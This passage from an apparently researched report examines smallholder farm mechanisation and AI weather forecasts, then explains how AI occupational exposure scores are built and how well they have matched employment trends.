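African leaders later set a target of eliminating the hand hoe by 2025. At a 2015 summit, the chair of the African Union Commission gave each head of state a power tiller to mark the campaign. In February 2026, Bechdol wrote that millions of farmers, most of them women, still relied on hand tools.

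### Renting instead of buying

Smallholders in Bangladesh mechanised without owning the machines. Machines prepared 30% of the cultivated area in the mid-1990s and 95% in 2015 (Takeshima, 2016, *Agricultural mechanization and south-south knowledge exchange*). Power tillers did three-quarters of this work, including on farms averaging half a hectare of cropland. By 2022 the country had 700,000 power tillers, according to the South Asian cereals research programme CSISA (2022).

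Only 1.9% of farm households owned a power tiller in 2019, and 95% of the rice farmers who used one in 2018 rented it. An owner tills his own land and then works for his neighbours, which gives the machine more work than any single farm could. *Mechanizing agriculture*, which reports a randomised trial of machinery rental in India, notes that renting was also a step towards mechanisation in countries that are now rich.

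Cheap imports made this possible. A cyclone in 1988 killed many of the animals that pulled Bangladesh's ploughs, so the government removed barriers to importing small Chinese engines and tillers. Local workshops learned to make the spare parts and now meet 79% of the country's demand for them. African governments, by contrast, had mostly imported large tractors and run the hire services themselves.

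Machine harvesting spread later. The share of farmers harvesting boro rice, the main winter crop, by machine rose from 1% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, after the government subsidised almost 9,000 combines. Bakhtiar and colleagues compared areas that received many combines with areas that received few. They estimate that the extra machines raised the share of farmers harvesting by machine by 17 percentage points, increased yields by 12% and cut labour costs by 38%.

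The last figure seems too large to be a direct effect of the machines. If 17% of farmers switched to combines and stopped paying for labour entirely, average labour costs would fall by about 17%. The combines may also have lowered local wages by reducing the demand for harvest workers, which would save money for farmers still harvesting by hand. Otherwise, the two groups of areas probably differed in some way that the analysis missed.

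The subsidy programme also had serious problems. When the researchers tried to trace 552 combines on the government's list, they couldn't find 28% of them. Some importers charged more than double what they had paid for the machines.

Renting lets farmers with little land use machines, but someone still has to be able to buy the machine. Of the combine operators surveyed, 83% owned at least three hectares, six times the size of an average Bangladeshi farm. Very small farms may also be less attractive customers. IFPRI's *What are the ground-level challenges associated with agricultural mechanization?* (2023) reports that larger farms use power tillers more. The difference can't be very large among rice farmers, though, since 98% of them used some machine for tilling in 2018.

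Machine owners can find more work by travelling. In China, combine crews follow the ripening wheat north, which gives them a much longer season than they would have in any one district. In Bangladesh, 61% of the combine operators work outside their home district, even though owners of subsidised machines need official permission to take them elsewhere.

Tractor hire is harder to run in much of Africa. Farms are further apart and roads are worse, so a tractor spends more time and fuel reaching its next customer. Where farmers depend on rain, everyone in an area also wants to plough in the same few weeks. The tractors tend to be larger and more expensive than a power tiller, so each one needs more customers to cover its cost. Smaller machines might help. FAO's *Machine power that empowers* (2026) reports that a Tanzanian university is developing a compact tractor with private companies.

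Spraying drones avoid some of these difficulties because they fly over poor roads, steep ground and field boundaries, and an operator can move one between farms in the back of a car. Operators in China and other parts of Asia spray small fields for a fee, and FAO describes a Nigerian, Femi Adekoya, who does the same and trains other young people. Most of these drones spray the whole field along a planned route, much as a tractor would, without examining each plant as a picking robot must.

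### Weather forecasts by text message

Farmers also have to decide when to plant, and AI help with that decision has reached smallholders very quickly. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers by text message. That is more than a fifth of the number of farms in the country. A pilot in 2024 sent seasonal rainfall forecasts to 8.6 million farmers.

The start of the monsoon matters because seeds sown too early can die if the rain stops. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, researchers tested several forecasting models and found two that best predicted when the rains would arrive. One was Google's NeuralGCM, which combines the physics of the atmosphere with machine learning, and the other came from Europe's weather centre. The team combined the two models with historical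 rainfall records, and the resulting forecast correctly predicted a pause of about three weeks in the monsoon's progress north.

Farmers act on such forecasts. In *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, Precision Development, a non-profit that sends farmers advice by phone, describes research in which farmers who learned that the season would be shorter than they expected planted less land. Planting less limits their losses in a bad year.

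The claims about income need more caution. The University of Chicago says its earlier research found that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes, but that research did not measure what happened to the 38 million farmers in 2025. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports an estimate by the Chicago economist Michael Kremer that AI forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kremer's university led the evaluation of the models, so an independent estimate would be more convincing. But text-message forecasts are so cheap to send that they could be worth the money even if the true benefit were a small fraction of this.

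It costs very little to send the same forecast to another farmer, and a farmer with half a hectare can use it as easily as one with fifty. Machines are harder to spread. Bangladesh spent $163 million subsidizing combines. If all of them worked and served the average number of customers, they would reach about 1.9 million farmers, at a cost to the government of about $85 per farmer.

Few smallholders had a reliable monsoon forecast before, so the AI forecast messages gave them new information and didn't replace anyone they had been paying. AI hasn't automated the thinking on small farms, because a farmer still has to decide what to do about the forecast. Even a farmer who knows that the rain will come early may be unable to hoe the whole field in time.

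### Whether small farms have resisted automation

A Bangladeshi rice farmer almost certainly has the field tilled by machine, while a farmer in much of Africa prepares the soil with a hoe. Machines can plough in both places, despite the differences in soils and crops. Whether farmers use them depends mainly on whether they need to plough and whether somebody nearby can make a living by hiring out the machines.

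On many small farms, the machine for the job already existed, but nobody could have made money by bringing it there. "Resisted automation" is therefore a misleading description of most of this hand work, because it suggests that engineers tried to build a machine and found it too difficult, as they did with strawberries. The African tractor schemes are a partial exception, because governments did try to bring in machines. Their tractors could plough, but the governments failed at running a hire service.

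Some smallholder tasks may be difficult for machines as well as unprofitable to mechanise. Machines planted less than 1% of Bangladesh's boro rice farms in 2023, even though farmers there were used to renting equipment and the government was subsidising transplanters. Setting out seedlings takes more precision than tilling, but cost and the way farmers raise their seedlings are probably bigger obstacles, since Japanese farmers have used transplanters for decades. Picking coffee or mangoes is harder to mechanise, because smallholders would need a robot that can find and pick ripe fruit and an owner willing to take it from one half-hectare plot to the next.

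## How exposure scores are built and how they rate farm work

Most exposure scores would be the same for a Bangladeshi farmer who rents a power tiller and a Tanzanian farmer who prepares the soil with a hoe. The scores depend on what a job involves and what a technology can do, not on wages, farm size or whether anyone nearby hires out machines. Most of them also start from O*NET, the US government's database of each occupation's tasks and abilities, so they describe American jobs. The International Labour Organization (ILO) warns in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that the same job title may cover quite different work in another country.

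### What a score can mean

Some of the scores below measure whether a machine could do a job's tasks or speed them up, while others measure how much people already use the technology for those tasks. None is a forecast of job loss, which would also have to account for such factors as what the workers earn, what the machine costs and whether cheaper production would lead people to buy more.

Strawberry picking shows how far technical feasibility can differ from current use and job losses. Robots have picked strawberries in greenhouse trials, so the task is technically possible there, but current use is close to zero. How many pickers will lose their jobs depends partly on wages and visas, which robot tests can't measure.

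The AI company Cohere (2026) explains that evidence about AI's actual effect on jobs is still inconclusive, so researchers fall back on exposure scores to estimate which jobs it could affect.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 probabilities

The best-known scores come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated the probability that computers and robots could take over each of 702 American occupations.

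Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. Dishwashers, cashiers and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and chief executives got a 0.

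They then took nine numbers for each occupation from O*NET to represent the parts of work they expected to be hardest to automate. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces and awkward positions. Two represent creativity, namely originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four represent social intelligence, and they are social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

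A statistical method, the Gaussian process classifier, learned how the labels depended on these numbers. Each occupation is a point in a space with nine dimensions, and each has a hidden value, f, for how automatable it is. The classifier assumes that occupations close together have similar values of f, and that the similarity fades with distance. It estimates f for a new occupation mainly from the labelled ones nearby, then converts it into a probability:

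P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is also the probability for an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones. Ignoring the uncertainty in f, a probability of 0.87 corresponds to an f of about 1.9, and 0.13 to about −1.9. Unlike simpler methods, the classifier can learn that one number matters only when another is high.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This shows the researchers had labelled the occupations consistently, though they could have been consistently wrong about what machines can do.

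Occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment. Frey and Osborne called these jobs "at risk", perhaps within a decade or two, but they did not estimate how many employers would automate. They acknowledged that this would depend on wages, the price of equipment and labour shortages, all of which their method leaves out.

| Occupation | Probability |
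|---|---|
| Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 0.047 |
| Software developers, systems software | 0.13 |
| Graders and sorters of agricultural products | 0.41 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Supervisors of farming, fishing and forestry workers | 0.57 |
| Miscellaneous agricultural workers | 0.87 |
| Farm labour contractors | 0.97 |

Farm managers had one of the lowest estimated probabilities of automation in the economy, the same as mathematicians, while the crop pickers they employ were near the top of the range.

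### Why field hands scored 0.87

This result is surprising because Frey and Osborne had named perception and manipulation as obstacles to automation. They wrote that robots struggled to identify objects in cluttered surroundings and to handle irregular ones, which are the same difficulties that make fruit picking hard. They thought engineers were unlikely to fully solve these problems within a decade or two.

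None of the 70 labelled occupations was a job in a crop field, so the score for field hands had to be based on their similarity to other workers. Like dishwashers and machine operators, field hands need little negotiation or originality, and the researchers had labelled many such jobs as automatable.

Dexterity did little to offset this. On O*NET's scale, the average level of manual dexterity was 36 in occupations with a high probability of automation and only 22 in those with a low probability. Finger dexterity and cramped work spaces also averaged higher in the high-probability group, because most of the safest jobs are professional and managerial ones that need little skill with the hands. Originality averaged 51 in the low-probability occupations and 32 in the high-probability ones. These averages don't show exactly how the classifier used each number, but they make the field hands' score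 much easier to understand.

The researchers had labelled hunters and trappers as not automatable, but the classifier allows for mistaken labels, so its output can contradict them. It gave the job a 0.77 probability of being automatable.

O*NET's dexterity scale also measures what is difficult for people. Its example of a medium level is "Pack oranges in crates as quickly as possible", and its example of a high level is open-heart surgery. Most people could pack oranges and very few could operate on a heart, but given Moravec's paradox, we can't infer much from that about which parts of a job will be hard for a robot. None of the nine numbers measures whether leaves hide the fruit or the light keeps changing.

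The breadth of the occupation may also have affected its score. "Miscellaneous agricultural workers" includes tractor drivers and ranch hands as well as pickers, and Frey and Osborne averaged O*NET's figures when they combined detailed occupations. They described agricultural vehicles as "imminently automatable". That description looks reasonable now that growers have bought hundreds of driverless sprayers, but it would have been much less reasonable for strawberry picking.

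The 0.87 score for field hands could turn out to be right in the long run, because people can simplify a task so that a machine can do it. Frey and Osborne tried to allow for this, giving the example of warehouses where robots use stickers on the floor to work out where they are. The tomato bred for machine harvesting is the same kind of solution. But the classifier had no information about which crops people could redesign, so the score would be right mostly by luck.

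Graders and sorters score 0.41, which makes them appear much safer than pickers. That score is harder to defend, because electronic sensors had been sorting tomatoes on Californian harvesters since the 1970s.

### Scores from patents and abilities

The economist Michael Webb used patents instead of expert opinion as evidence of what machines can do. According to the ILO, he found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. For example, a patent for a fruit-picking machine would contribute the pair "pick, fruit". The more a job's tasks overlap with the patents, the higher its score.

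Webb calculated separate scores for robots, software and AI. This helps in studying farm work because one job can rank high for robots and low for AI. Patents on mechanical harvesters should raise a fruit picker's robot score, but only patents that mention techniques such as neural networks would raise the AI score. The occupations with the highest AI scores are in business and finance, computing, and architecture and engineering.

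Patents are better evidence of what inventors are working on than of what machines can do. A score built on the patents that followed the end of the Bracero programme would have shown strawberry pickers becoming more exposed, even though inventors were failing to build machines that could replace them.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from abilities instead of tasks. They took expert assessments of progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Then they paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge how closely each area relates to each ability listed in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm–hand steadiness. An occupation's score is the average across its abilities, weighted by their importance to the job. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, which extends the index to 23 OECD countries, describes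 it as measuring how much occupations rely on abilities in which AI has made the most progress.

A field hand needs stamina and steady arms, which have little to do with language modelling, so the method should give the job a low score. A farm manager reads, listens and makes plans, and should score higher. Frey and Osborne ranked the two jobs in the opposite order.

The relationship between exposure and pay has also reversed. The ILO reports a correlation of −0.56 between wages and Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so lower-paid workers seemed more at risk. On newer measures, better-paid workers tend to be more exposed. The correlation with wages is 0.27 for Webb's AI score and 0.54 for the index by Felten and colleagues.

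### A rubric for language models

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked more narrowly whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs for each of the 19,265 tasks in O*NET without making the result worse.

If the model could do this by itself, the task gets the label E1. If it would need extra software built around it, the label is E2. Everything else is E0. Both people and an early version of GPT-4 applied the labels. The preferred score, β (beta), counts an E1 task fully and an E2 task by half:

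β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks with each label. Tasks that O*NET lists as core count twice as much as supplementary ones.

Take a simplified field job with two tasks. The core task is picking strawberries and the supplementary one is recording how much pesticide the crew has used. A language model can't pick a strawberry, so that task would be E0 and count as 0. An app that turned spoken notes into a finished record might halve the time spent on the other task, which would make it E2 and count as 0.5. The job's score is then:

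β = (2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.17

If record-keeping were the core task and picking the supplementary one, as on a farm where the manager helps with the harvest, β would be 0.33. For comparison, human raters gave the average occupation 0.30.

These labels are illustrative, but they fit the published pattern. Eloundou and colleagues found that agriculture, manufacturing and mining had lower exposure than industries that process information. No workers in the occupations that need the least preparation had jobs with a β above 0.5, compared with about a third of workers in occupations that need considerable preparation.

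The rubric behind β covers only language models and the software around them, so strawberry picking would still be rated E0 even if a company began selling a robot that did it perfectly. Frey and Osborne had asked about computer-controlled equipment of every kind, so much of the fall in field hands' exposure since 2013 comes from asking about a different technology.

Eloundou and colleagues don't distinguish between tasks that AI takes over and tasks where it makes the worker faster, so a high β doesn't necessarily mean job loss. They estimated that 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. But the employment data behind such totals mainly cover employees in the formal economy who have legal status, which leaves out many farmers, who work for themselves, and much of the undocumented workforce in the fields.

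### What people already use AI for

In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a measure of current use called "observed exposure". Anthropic starts from β and then checks which of the feasible tasks people actually give to Claude at work.

A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if Claude assists a person. Anthropic then averages across an occupation's tasks according to how much time workers spend on each.

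Weighting tasks by time makes a big difference to farm work. Suppose the strawberry picker from the earlier example spends ten minutes of an eight-hour day on pesticide records. Even if Claude did all of the record-keeping, observed exposure would be only 2%. It would be 1% if Claude only assisted, and zero if too few of Claude's users did this task for it to count. The same job had a β of 17%, because β doesn't account for how long each task takes.

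Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. For computing and mathematical jobs as a group, β was 94% but observed exposure was only 33%, so people were using Claude for much less than it could theoretically do. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and dishwashers, had no observed exposure.

Anthropic gives pruning trees and operating farm machinery as examples of tasks that "remain beyond AI's reach". That is true of chatbots but too broad a claim about AI in general, since driverless sprayers already work in orchards. This kind of automation doesn't appear in Anthropic's data because it doesn't require Claude, so tractor drivers' observed exposure would still be zero even if a farm replaced all of them.

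Anthropic also compared its measure with the US government's employment projections. Projected growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in observed exposure. Projected growth had no such relationship with β alone, which measures technical possibility, and this is a good reason not to treat technical possibility as a job forecast.

### An index built on Moravec's paradox

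Language models' abilities change quickly, so scores based on them soon go out of date. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by scoring how automatable a task is in principle. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning easiest to automate.

The first factor, performance variance (PV), is how much trained workers differ in skill at the task. It comes from the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. Nearly everyone is good at skills that evolved long ago, such as grasping, but mathematical ability varies widely. Large differences between workers therefore suggest that a task may be easy for machines. Data abundance (DA) is how many digital examples of the task exist. Tacit knowledge (TK) scores high when the task needs little of it. The algorithmic gap (AG) scores high when the task doesn't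 depend on things the brain does especially efficiently, such as combining touch with sight.

An occupation's score is the average of the four factors across its tasks, with core tasks counting double:

Score = Σ w × (PV + DA + TK + AG) / 4, divided by Σ w

Here w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. Strawberry picking might get 1 for performance variance, since some pickers are much faster than others, and 0 for both data and the algorithmic gap. It would probably get 2 for tacit knowledge, making its overall score 0.75. Debugging software might get 1 for tacit knowledge and 2 for each of the other three, making its overall score 1.75.

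Schaal instructs the models to judge tacit knowledge largely by whether a task takes years of training and seniority. Entry-level workers pick strawberries, so by that definition the job needs very little tacit knowledge, which fits its score of 2. Polanyi meant knowledge that people can't put into words, and pickers have plenty of it. By his definition, picking might get a 0, and its overall score would fall to 0.25.

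Agriculture, construction and maintenance were the three least exposed job categories. Management, science and STEM jobs were the most exposed. The models' instructions were to give low marks to tasks that need a lot of physical manipulation, so this ranking is not independent evidence for Moravec's paradox. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with β and negatively with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

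It is unclear where farm managers fit. Schaal sorted occupations into categories by keyword, and "Farmers, Ranchers, and Other Agricultural Managers" contains words that suggest both agriculture, which is among the least exposed categories, and management, which is among the most exposed.

### A measure that includes physical skills

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a broader measure. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares what an occupation requires with what current AI can do in nine areas, which are listed in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Six concern thinking, language and dealing with people, and the other three are vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence.

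The OECD had already defined a five-level scale for each area, with level 5 equivalent to human ability, and placed current AI between levels 2 and 3. The new measure combines AI's shortfalls into a "capability gap" for each occupation. A small gap means high exposure, whereas in the other scores a high number does.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports an overall gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support, the most exposed group. Production workers, many of them in factories, come next at 2.0, followed by food preparation and serving at 2.5. Legal occupations look considerably less exposed, with a gap of 5.8. When a measure includes physical skills, cognitive work no longer consistently ranks as more exposed than manual work.

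Field hands probably have a larger gap than factory workers, because the OECD found larger gaps in jobs with physical work that isn't standardised. But a total can be misleading for a job like picking, because a robot that can't grasp the fruit can't do the job, however well it does everything else. Suppose AI fell one level short in manipulation and one in robotic intelligence, but met every other requirement of a job. If the index simply adds the shortfalls, the gap would be 2.0, and the job would look more exposed than sales work.

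Programmers were not in the most exposed group, but the OECD found that exposure would spread to computing if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level. Models have improved since the OECD rated them, so this may already have happened.

### Three jobs under each measure

The 2013 probabilities and Anthropic's 75% are scores for individual occupations. Entries with "probably" are inferences from how the method works, and the other entries describe each job's wider group.

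| Measure | What it measures | Field worker | Farm manager | Programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Technical possibility, all computer-controlled equipment | 0.87 | 0.047 | 0.48 (systems software developer: 0.13) |
| Webb | Overlap with patents | Probably higher for robots than for AI | No clear direction | High for AI |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Technical possibility, based on abilities | Probably low | Probably higher than field worker | High |
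| Eloundou and colleagues (β) | Technical possibility, language models | Low | Probably higher than field worker | 94% for computing and mathematical jobs |
| Anthropic | Current use of Claude | Probably near zero | Probably limited to office tasks | 75% |
| Schaal | Technical possibility in principle | Low | High as management, low as agriculture | High |
| OECD | Technical possibility, including physical skills | Probably less exposed than factory work | Probably low | Medium, rising if AI's cognitive abilities improve |

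Between 2013 and 2026, field workers' jobs went from being rated among the most exposed to among the least, even though robots got better at picking fruit. Programmers' ratings moved the other way, which reflects real progress, because language models learned to write code.

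## How the exposure rankings compare with what happened

Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking is more than a decade old, and the newer scores for language models are about three years old. Neither has reliably predicted which jobs would shrink, although the 2013 ranking has been more accurate than the farm figures alone would suggest.

### What would count as a miss

The 2013 forecast is hard to test because its deadline of a decade or two could be any year from 2023 to 2033. It also concerned only what machines could do, so it could still be right even if an occupation kept all its workers.

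One occupation can't show whether the exposure scores are accurate. If field workers' score of 0.87 is an accurate probability that their job can be automated, about one in eight jobs with that score should turn out not to be automatable.

Judging the ranking as a whole is fairer. If it is right, machines should be able to do most of the jobs that scored above 0.7 by 2033. They can't yet do a fruit picker's job, but there are seven years left. The ranking could be right about machines and still fail as a guide to employment, if jobs above 0.7 have grown just as fast as jobs below 0.3 by then.

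Similar forecasts have failed before. Anthropic cites a prominent study that identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

### Employment since 2013

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* estimates how many Americans worked in each job in 2013, based on a large household survey. The Bureau has since published figures for 2025 from the same survey.

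| Occupation | 2013 risk score | Employed in 2013 | Employed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | – | 143.9 million | 163.5 million | +14% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry workers | 0.87 for field workers | 964,000 | 1,000,000 | +4% |
| Farmers and farm managers | 0.047 | 929,000 | 810,000 | −13% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 489,000 | 381,000 | −22% |
| Software developers | 0.13 for systems software | 1,103,000 | 2,254,000 | +104% |
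| Technical writers | 0.89 | 70,000 | 54,000 | −23% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.97 | 101,000 | 73,000 | −28% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 93,000 | 26,000 | −72% |
| All office and administrative support | Varies by job | 17.8 million | 16.4 million | −8% |

Field workers made up 70% of the farming, fishing and forestry group in 2013. That group grew slightly, while the number of farmers and farm managers fell by 13%, so Frey and Osborne's ranking put the two in the wrong order. Bigger equipment probably contributed to the loss of farmers by letting one family run more land, which didn't require machines that could make a farmer's decisions.

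The 4% growth is too small to mean much. In FRED's *Employed full time* series, from the same survey, the number of full-time hired farm workers rose from 562,000 in 2001 to 618,000 in 2002, then fell to 511,000 by 2004. A household survey can also easily miss guest workers who live in employers' housing, and there are now far more of them. The safest conclusion is that field work has not collapsed.

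The ranking looks more accurate outside farming. Telemarketers, counter clerks and technical writers had high scores, and all three occupations shrank while total employment grew. Software developers had a low score, and their number doubled. Exceptions include restaurant hosts, who scored 0.97 but whose number grew by 9%, and editors, who scored 0.055 but whose number fell by 25%.

These figures can't show how much of each change was due to automation. Output can help separate the causes, because domestic output should fall along with employment if imports replace workers, but hold up if machines do, as it did with Californian tomatoes after 1964. The number of programmers probably didn't fall because Americans wanted less software, since the number of developers rose by more than a million. Employers may have changed some programmers' job titles to "developer", and some of the work may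 have moved abroad. Telemarketing could have declined because of call-blocking and overseas call centres as well as automated calls.

Guest workers kept up the supply of pickers, while imports of crops such as tomatoes reduced the number that growers needed. Robots had almost no effect on either the supply of pickers or the demand for them.

A broader comparison partly supports the 2013 ranking. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Georgieff and Milanez, which found that employment in the jobs Frey and Osborne considered most at risk had grown, but more slowly than in low-risk jobs. The slower growth fits the ranking reasonably well, but the fact that these jobs grew at all counts against the expectation that half of all jobs would vanish.

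### Old risk scores and Copilot use

*Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), tested an old and a new ranking on the same period, 2019 to 2024. The new ranking uses "AI applicability" scores from a study of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A job scores high if people use Copilot for a broad share of its work activities and Copilot does them successfully.

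The Copilot study listed the 40 jobs with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues matched 70 of these 80 jobs to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and compared them with official data on employment and pay.

| 2013 risk score | Number of jobs | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.70) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
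| Low (below 0.30) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk jobs did best, as the 2013 ranking would predict, but the moderate-risk jobs did worse than the high-risk ones. This second result depends on fashion and artists' models, whose employment rose by 131%, because the averages give every job equal weight, however few people do it. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. Prosthodontists (dentists who make and fit replacement teeth), whose number grew by 55%, also raise the low-risk average considerably. Without them it would be about 5%, which still leaves a clear gap between high and low risk.

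Wages rose by more than a fifth in all three groups during a period of high inflation, so they don't help distinguish the groups. Broady and colleagues also point out that average pay can rise because the lowest-paid workers have left.

The largest losses among high-risk jobs were mostly in clerical and telephone work. Employment fell by 47% for switchboard operators and by 16% for brokerage clerks. Employment of technical writers rose by 9% in this data, which comes from employers, but fell in the household survey between 2013 and 2025. Both could be true because the periods differ, but the household survey includes very few technical writers, so its figure for them may be wrong.

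For the Copilot scores, Broady and colleagues add up total employment instead of averaging across jobs. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the jobs where AI is most applicable, such as writing, sales and customer service. It fell by 1% in the jobs where AI is least applicable, most of them manual. They suggest that AI may have helped workers in the exposed jobs more than it replaced them.

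However, the comparison depends heavily on the start date. The pandemic cut employment in the manual jobs by 9.5% in 2020, compared with 4.2% in the jobs suited to Copilot. ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022, so most of the change since 2019 can't be due to chatbots. From 2022 to 2024, the paper's own figures imply growth of 5.7% in the least applicable jobs and less than 2% in the most applicable. That reverses the order, as we would expect if AI had begun to reduce hiring. But the manual jobs were still recovering from the pandemic, so this isn't strong evidence either.

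None of the 70 jobs is crop work, so the paper tests exposure scores in general, not the scores for farm workers.

### The top and bottom changed places

Gao and Huang examined how the rankings had changed. They suspected that a single score for each occupation hides large differences between its tasks. A plumber mending a burst pipe, for example, takes the address, reassures the customer, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section and sends a bill. A language model could already write the bill, but it can't cut out the damaged section.

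Gao and Huang used several AI models to break 1,961 work activities in the O*NET database into 15,817 small steps. Four models each drafted a list of steps for an activity and voted on the best version, and three stronger models settled most of the close votes. Software grouped the steps by the meaning of their descriptions, without using any exposure scores. Gao and Huang then compared the groups on four measures of exposure.

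Physical work with tools and work involving planning and design ranked near opposite ends of the exposure scale, but which was more exposed depended on the measure.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Gao and Huang's own index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |

The same reversal appears across 618 occupations. Jobs rated safer in 2013 tended to involve more language, the kind of work that language models have since learned to do. The correlation between the 2013 risk score and the share of steps that consist mainly of language was −0.40, where −1 would mean that the risk score always fell as the language share rose and 0 would mean no relationship.

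Gao and Huang stress that only the extremes of the ranking changed places. Across occupations, the correlation between the 2013 scores and their own index was −0.08. For most jobs in the middle, the old score is almost useless for predicting the new one.

Gao and Huang accept that the reversal comes partly from newer measures leaving out robots, but they argue that this doesn't fully explain it. The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which predates ChatGPT, already ranked planning above physical work. However, some of the AI applications it covers involve language, so it is not fully independent evidence.

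The method also has weaknesses. AI models wrote the steps without input from workers, and may have left out parts of a job that are hard to describe. Such omissions would matter especially for fruit picking, where the skill is largely tacit.

### Early signs in white-collar jobs

The newer ranking puts office and technical work near the top, so if it predicts job losses, they should appear in those jobs first. Anthropic looked for such losses in unemployment data up to early 2026. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, its measure of what people use Claude for at work, with the 30% who had none. Unemployment had risen very slightly more in the exposed group since ChatGPT came out, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

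The comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so Anthropic would have seen it if AI had caused a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, unemployment in management and professional jobs was 2.5% in 2025, compared with 4.3% for all workers.

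Hiring of young people looks worse. Anthropic found that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate for occupations with no exposure held steady. Older workers saw no such fall. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because employers slowed hiring.

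Anthropic's result is only just statistically significant, and there are other explanations. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college. Still, two studies with different data found effects in the same direction. A slowdown in hiring is also compatible with flat unemployment, because a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

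The household survey's job totals are more encouraging. Between 2024 and 2025, employment rose by 5% in computer and mathematical occupations and by 4% in office support, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau warns that the two years are not strictly comparable, because it updated its population estimates and collected no data in October 2025. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a rapid collapse of white-collar work.

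AI could also change the mix of jobs without changing the total. Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Afraid of AI?*, found no detectable effect of AI exposure on firms' total employment, but more exposed firms had shifted towards more skilled workers. Gao and Huang suggest that AI may first take over routine steps that occur in every occupation, such as reviewing and recording, which make up about a third of the steps in their data. Firms would then need fewer support staff for each specialist, and this change might not appear in counts of workers by occupation for some time. This is a hypothesis, but it fits weak hiring of beginners better than the idea that whole occupations disappear does.

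So far, the newer ranking has some support from hiring data but little from unemployment data. The evidence for it would be much stronger if the hiring gap kept growing and unemployment in the exposed jobs began to rise.

### Whether the scores measure AI

Even a clear decline in exposed jobs would not prove that AI had caused it. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that two of the leading scores, the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and the language-model score by Eloundou and colleagues, largely measure how much thinking a job involves. Rai compared these scores and Webb's patent score with separate measures of the cognitive and manual ability that 773 occupations require.

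| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with manual ability |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.70 | −0.83 |

The two scores also have a correlation of 0.86 with each other, so they aren't independent evidence. Webb's score has almost no correlation with either of them and a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive ability, so Rai's objection applies less to it. As Rai acknowledges, though, this doesn't prove that it measures AI exposure correctly.

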